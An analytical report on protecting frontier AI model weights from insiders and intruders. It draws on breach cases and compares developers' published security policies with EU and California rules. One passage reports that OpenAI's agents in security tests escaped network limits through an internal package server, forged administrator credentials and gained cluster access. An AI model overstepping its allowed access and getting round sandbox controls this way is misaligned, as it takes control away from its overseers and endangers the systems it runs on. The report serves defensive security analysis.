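LastPass, a password storage company, published an account in March 2023 of how an attacker stole customer data through an employee's home computer. The attacker first broke into a software engineer's laptop and took source code and technical information. Opening the company's cloud backups also required decryption keys, which only four engineers could access. The attacker installed software that recorded keystrokes on the home computer of one of the four, and captured the master password to that engineer's work vault after the engineer had passed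 the second sign-in check. The attacker then used the keys in the vault to copy backups of customer data, in which passwords were encrypted but other details, such as website addresses, were not. The attacker was active in the storage systems for about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 26, 2022, and was hard to distinguish from the engineer because the credentials belonged to a real employee.

LastPass had separated its keys from its backups and given the keys to very few people, much as a careful AI developer would, but the attacker worked out whom to target. Limiting access to model weights to the low tens of people gives a developer little protection unless those people also work from secure machines.

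The intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 started much further from anything valuable. A group linked to Russian foreign intelligence guessed the password of an old test account that had no second sign-in factor. Through that account, the group reached a test application with broad rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. It used those rights to create more applications and give them access to mailboxes, then read the email of senior leaders and security staff. The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on January 12. In March, Microsoft said the group had used information from the emails to get into some of the company's source code repositories.

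A list of administrators would have missed that test account. Microsoft would have found it with a graph of control paths that included test environments and the rights that applications hold. The attackers at Stryker reportedly took over an administrator's account directly. Storm-0558 had earlier replayed an ordinary engineer's login token to read internal documents.

### How each rule would have applied

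LastPass had no model weights, so the table below uses each company's most sensitive data as the asset to be protected under the wide view.

| Case | Time before the company noticed | Narrow view | Wide view | Trust scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (convicted of theft) | More than 18 months | Doesn't cover him | Covers him only if he could change code that ran beside weights | Covers his second job, foreign contacts and travel |
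| Li (alleged) | About three weeks | Doesn't cover him | Covers him if his access included weights | Adds vetting and monitoring, which he might have passed |
| Liu (alleged) | Unknown | Covers the system that should have ended his access | Covers the same system | Adds obligations after leaving, which he could ignore |
| LastPass engineer | Up to 11 weeks | Covers the engineer as a holder of keys | Covers the engineer | No help, because the engineer was honest |
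| Microsoft test application | Six or seven weeks | Covers it if indirect control counts | Covers it | No help, because the account belonged to a program |

The strict version of the narrow view, with indirect control included, covers the outsiders well but the insiders badly, and the trust scale does the opposite. The wide view covers the most cases, but whether it covers Ding and Li depends on permissions that the court documents don't describe.

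### Code, documents and weights

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Ding's convictions concern the infrastructure used to train models. Beck Reed Riden's list of what xAI claims to have lost includes source code, cluster designs and business plans, but not weights, although xAI's first complaint includes weights in its general description of the company's trade secrets.

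Weights have leaked after a developer gave them to outsiders. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a copy publicly. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither was the strongest model of its day, and nobody had to break into either developer's systems. The Mistral leak supports applying the same strict rules to compressed copies as to the original, and to staff at companies that host those copies.

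The thefts of code are a poor guide to how hard it would be to take weights, because the files differ so much in size. If a line of code averages 40 bytes, the code in X Corp.'s suit would take up:

6 million lines × 40 bytes = 240 megabytes

A 4-bit copy of a one-terabyte model is 250 gigabytes, about 1,000 times larger than the code. Under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take 71 years to send out the model and 25 days to send out the code. But size protects the weights only while they stay behind such a limit. A researcher with the 250 gigabytes on her laptop can copy them in about 42 minutes to a USB drive that writes 100 megabytes a second.

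### Thefts that nobody reports

Employers are most likely to catch people who draw attention to themselves. Ding pitched a startup in public and Li left for a direct competitor, either of which gives a company an obvious reason to search a laptop. An engineer who copied files for a foreign government and stayed in her job would give it no such reason. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent people who left to make money and underrepresent those recruited by a state.

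Companies also choose which thefts to make public. A developer whose weights were stolen might stay quiet because a lawsuit could frighten its investors, or an intelligence service could ask it to say nothing during an investigation. Some victims won't know about the theft. If a state ran a stolen model only on its own machines, the developer might never see any sign of the copy.

Even the number of engineers among the accused says little about how risky engineers are, because there are so many of them. The invented developer has 60 researchers and 28 permanent members of its top tier. If everyone were equally likely to steal, researchers would still commit about two-thirds of the thefts:

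60 ÷ (60 + 28) = 68 percent

### Administrators or researchers first

The outside intrusions give a developer good reason to secure its administrators and key holders first. Intruders used stolen credentials at LastPass and Microsoft, and each company could have blocked them with a familiar measure, such as keeping the vault off a home computer or removing an old application's rights. These controls also take relatively little effort because they affect few people.

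They would have done almost nothing to stop Ding or, if xAI is right, Li, because both could apparently read what they took as part of their jobs. The rules for administrators' workstations might have helped, since a machine without general web access can't easily upload files to a personal account. A list of approved destinations would need to distinguish personal accounts from company ones, because both may be on the same service, as in Ding's case.

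The cases support constrained interfaces for researchers less directly. Researchers can often run experiments without reading the weights, so a developer can keep the weights hidden from them. Google couldn't protect its design documents this way, because engineers usually have to read a document to use it. Nobody has yet shown publicly that such an interface stopped a real thief. But if one engineer with ordinary access can take secrets for a year before anyone notices, a developer that restricts its administrators' access but lets researchers copy weights to their laptops has left the easier route open.

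## What developers disclose and what rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of their rules for protecting model weights. None says how many people can access the weights or which administrators it treats as the most powerful. But their documents show how far each has committed to stopping employees who, like Linwei Ding, take material they already have access to.

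### OpenAI before and after July 2026

OpenAI's 2024 description of its research infrastructure is probably still its most detailed public account of who can access model weights. It covers multiparty authorization, expiring access, and the problem of staff requesting broader roles than they need. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles, and a person checked each suggestion. It also allowed exceptions to its controls when research required them and other safeguards compensated, but didn't say who could grant them. An outside consultancy had tested the research environment for weaknesses, but OpenAI didn't publish the firm's name or findings.

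In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents took over part of that infrastructure, starting from a system that few companies would put in the top tier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes security tests in which agents had no direct internet access but could install software from Artifactory, an internal package server. The server could reach the internet to fetch packages, so the agents sent their own requests through it. On July 13 they obtained the server's signing key and forged administrator credentials. By July 19 they had administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster and could reach secrets stored in the cloud. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products, but didn't say whether the agents could have reached any weights. A list of permitted destinations, which OpenAI relied on in 2024, gives little protection if a permitted server will forward requests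 anywhere.

The security requirements that OpenAI announced in August are strictest for work involving Astra or other models with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that taking over one job or service isn't enough for an intruder to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also wrote that it was "further controlling access to model weights", but didn't explain how. It didn't say whether the 2024 approval rule still applies, or whose standing privileges it reduced.

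CrowdStrike advised on the investigation of the July incident, and two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the models' behavior. According to OpenAI's descriptions, none of them examined which employees can copy weights.

### Which insiders Anthropic's policy covers

In October 2024 Anthropic listed plans, which it described as non-binding, for a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The plans were to introduce several clearance levels, give each role its own permissions, end persistent high-privilege access to weights, and build research tools that don't provide direct access to the weights. Together, these measures would give a developer something close to a trust scale, temporary administrators and constrained interfaces.

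When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 new controls, including two-person approval for access to weights. It did not report whether it had finished the research tools. It acknowledged that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

The ASL-3 standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, but a footnote excludes staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. It calls them "sophisticated" insiders. The word refers to a person's permissions, so it applies to a new researcher as much as to an experienced engineer. At the invented developer, it would have covered all the cluster administrators, researchers and inference operators before any changes to their access:

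12 + 60 + 25 = 97 of the 120 people in the original top tier

The five device-management administrators are harder to classify. They have no formal access to those systems, but they can take over the laptop of someone who has it, and the definition doesn't address this kind of indirect control.

Anthropic adopted this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. Until then, its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It activated ASL-3 mainly to stop large numbers of people with basic scientific training from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Such people would be more likely to get that help by tricking the model with prompts than by stealing the model, and relatively few employees were capable of theft. This argument is reasonable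 for amateurs, but it does little to reassure a developer worried about a state, because a state needs only one of those employees.

The definition also leaves it unclear how to classify the staff of cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Some of those companies build competing models, and the standard promises protection against corporate espionage. Anthropic has promised to stop a host's engineers if they count as a competitor's spies, but not if they count as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic does require its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access and protections against insiders.

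Anthropic has disclosed more outside checking than OpenAI. Auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, though Anthropic did not say what they were. It also holds several general security certifications. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it expected in its ASL-3 standard.

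### Anthropic's 2026 documents

Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include much stricter rules for insiders. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" couldn't use that access to cause catastrophic harm much more easily. It also recommends that the controls bind the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, and that the security of the weights roughly match SL4.

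For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans to research defenses against the best-resourced attackers. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, so its strictest language about insiders isn't a commitment.

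The policy refers to "regular-clearance" staff, which suggests that Anthropic did introduce some form of clearance levels. All of these employees can read its Risk Reports with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full text to all regular-clearance staff, but it changed this because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. These levels govern who can read documents, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they affect who can administer a cluster.

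Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports has not yet filled the gap. The February 2026 report includes a section on the company's main security controls. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on answers to more than two dozen questions, but it covers AI research rather than weight security. Anthropic also promises a third-party review roughly once a year, but that review will check only whether the company followed its own procedures, not how well they work.

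The August 2026 report describes an access failure at Anthropic's suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface. They used models outside their assigned work and had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the model but not copy its weights, so the incident is stronger evidence about how Anthropic tracks suppliers' staff than about how it protects weights.

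### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, used its own scale of security levels and described staff access more directly than later versions do. Level 1 restricted access to the most valuable models and locked down checkpoint storage. Level 2 stopped people outside the core research team from getting raw access to a model on their own, with exceptions for business need. At level 3, everyone had to use hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, so researchers would have worked much as identity administrators do. Level 4 added confidential computing.

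Google's framework described what the company might do as models became more dangerous, but not which level of its scale the company had reached. In 2025 Google replaced this scale with RAND's security levels (SLs). Google recommends about SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. These targets are easier to compare with those of other companies, but they no longer specify when a researcher would lose the ability to open a checkpoint alone.

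Meta's February 2025 framework allows only a core research team to access a model rated high risk, and only a small number of experts to access one rated critical risk. It doesn't define either group.

| Question | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Google DeepMind, 2024–2025 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cluster administrators named? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
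| Are researchers' rights limited? | Yes, by role and time | Fewer standing privileges, but not disclosed whose | Yes, access to weights expires | Yes, at the 2024 levels; present practice not disclosed | Yes, for high-risk models |
| Does access to weights need multiparty approval? | Yes | Not disclosed | Yes | Outside the core team, from level 2 of the 2024 scale | Not disclosed |
| Are insiders covered? | Yes, in general terms | AI agents yes, staff not disclosed | Only those without access to systems that process weights | Only through RAND's levels, from SL3 | Not disclosed |
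| Has an outsider checked? | Penetration test, findings not disclosed | Incident reviewed, staff access not disclosed | Audits of the design, findings not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't define "adequate". A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter,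 and Meta refused to sign.

Each signatory to the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders. The code doesn't distinguish insiders who have access from those who don't, so it is unclear whether a company could exclude the people Anthropic excluded in 2025.

For weights that the company hasn't released, the code's measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores them
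- strong encryption
- access only for the people and software that need it, with a review at least every six months
- interfaces that make copying harder, for example by limiting output
- background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably get access to the weights, or to the systems that manage that access

The last measure is close to the wide view, since it could apply to an identity administrator who has never opened a checkpoint. The code also calls for companies to limit how many people can reach the weights without a hardened interface, but it gives no number, so a developer that cut this group from 900 people to 800 could claim to have followed it. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The code doesn't rank administrators or mention privilege tiers.

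California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties", so it has to address insiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, and companies may withhold details that would weaken their security. A developer could give all its researchers permanent access to the weights and still comply, as long as its framework described that practice accurately.

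### Guidance from US agencies and research groups

The guidance closest to a tier model is advice on deploying AI systems that the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies published in April 2024. The agencies recommend separating administrators from ordinary users, requiring privileged access workstations for administrative work, and storing weights in a separate, highly restricted zone or a hardware security module. The advice is voluntary and mainly for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else. It doesn't settle whether a researcher who copies weights is a user or an administrator.

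The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the catalogue of federal security controls that the SL5 draft builds on. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that AI developers start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adapt them to training clusters. Those controls require separation of duties and least privilege but leave two-person approval optional, so a developer would have to add that requirement for model weights.

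The foundation found that the most widely used standards, including NIST's and the SOC 2 audits that many technology companies undergo, were not designed for AI training. Developers therefore have to treat their clusters as ordinary data centers or invent their own controls, and auditors have no consistent way to judge their security. A certificate such as Anthropic's SOC 2 is evidence of sound general security, but an outsider can learn little from it about how many people can copy the weights.

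RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving each person only the access they need, letting only authorized roles start or change a training run, and restricting sensitive data by clearance level. Neither it nor the European code divides administrators into tiers or limits their number. The only numerical limits come from RAND's earlier benchmarks for model weights, which no law requires developers to follow.

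### Estimates of developers' present security level

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. No company publishes its level, so she called this her own estimate, though her task force includes people from across the industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The two estimates are consistent with modest progress over the year, but they come from different people and neither rests on a published audit.

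Even if the higher estimate is right, developers are one level short of stopping the state operations assumed here. That estimate may also be too high, because RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access, whom Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded. A developer with the same exclusion could defend against criminal gangs as well as SL3 requires without having tried to defend against those insiders.
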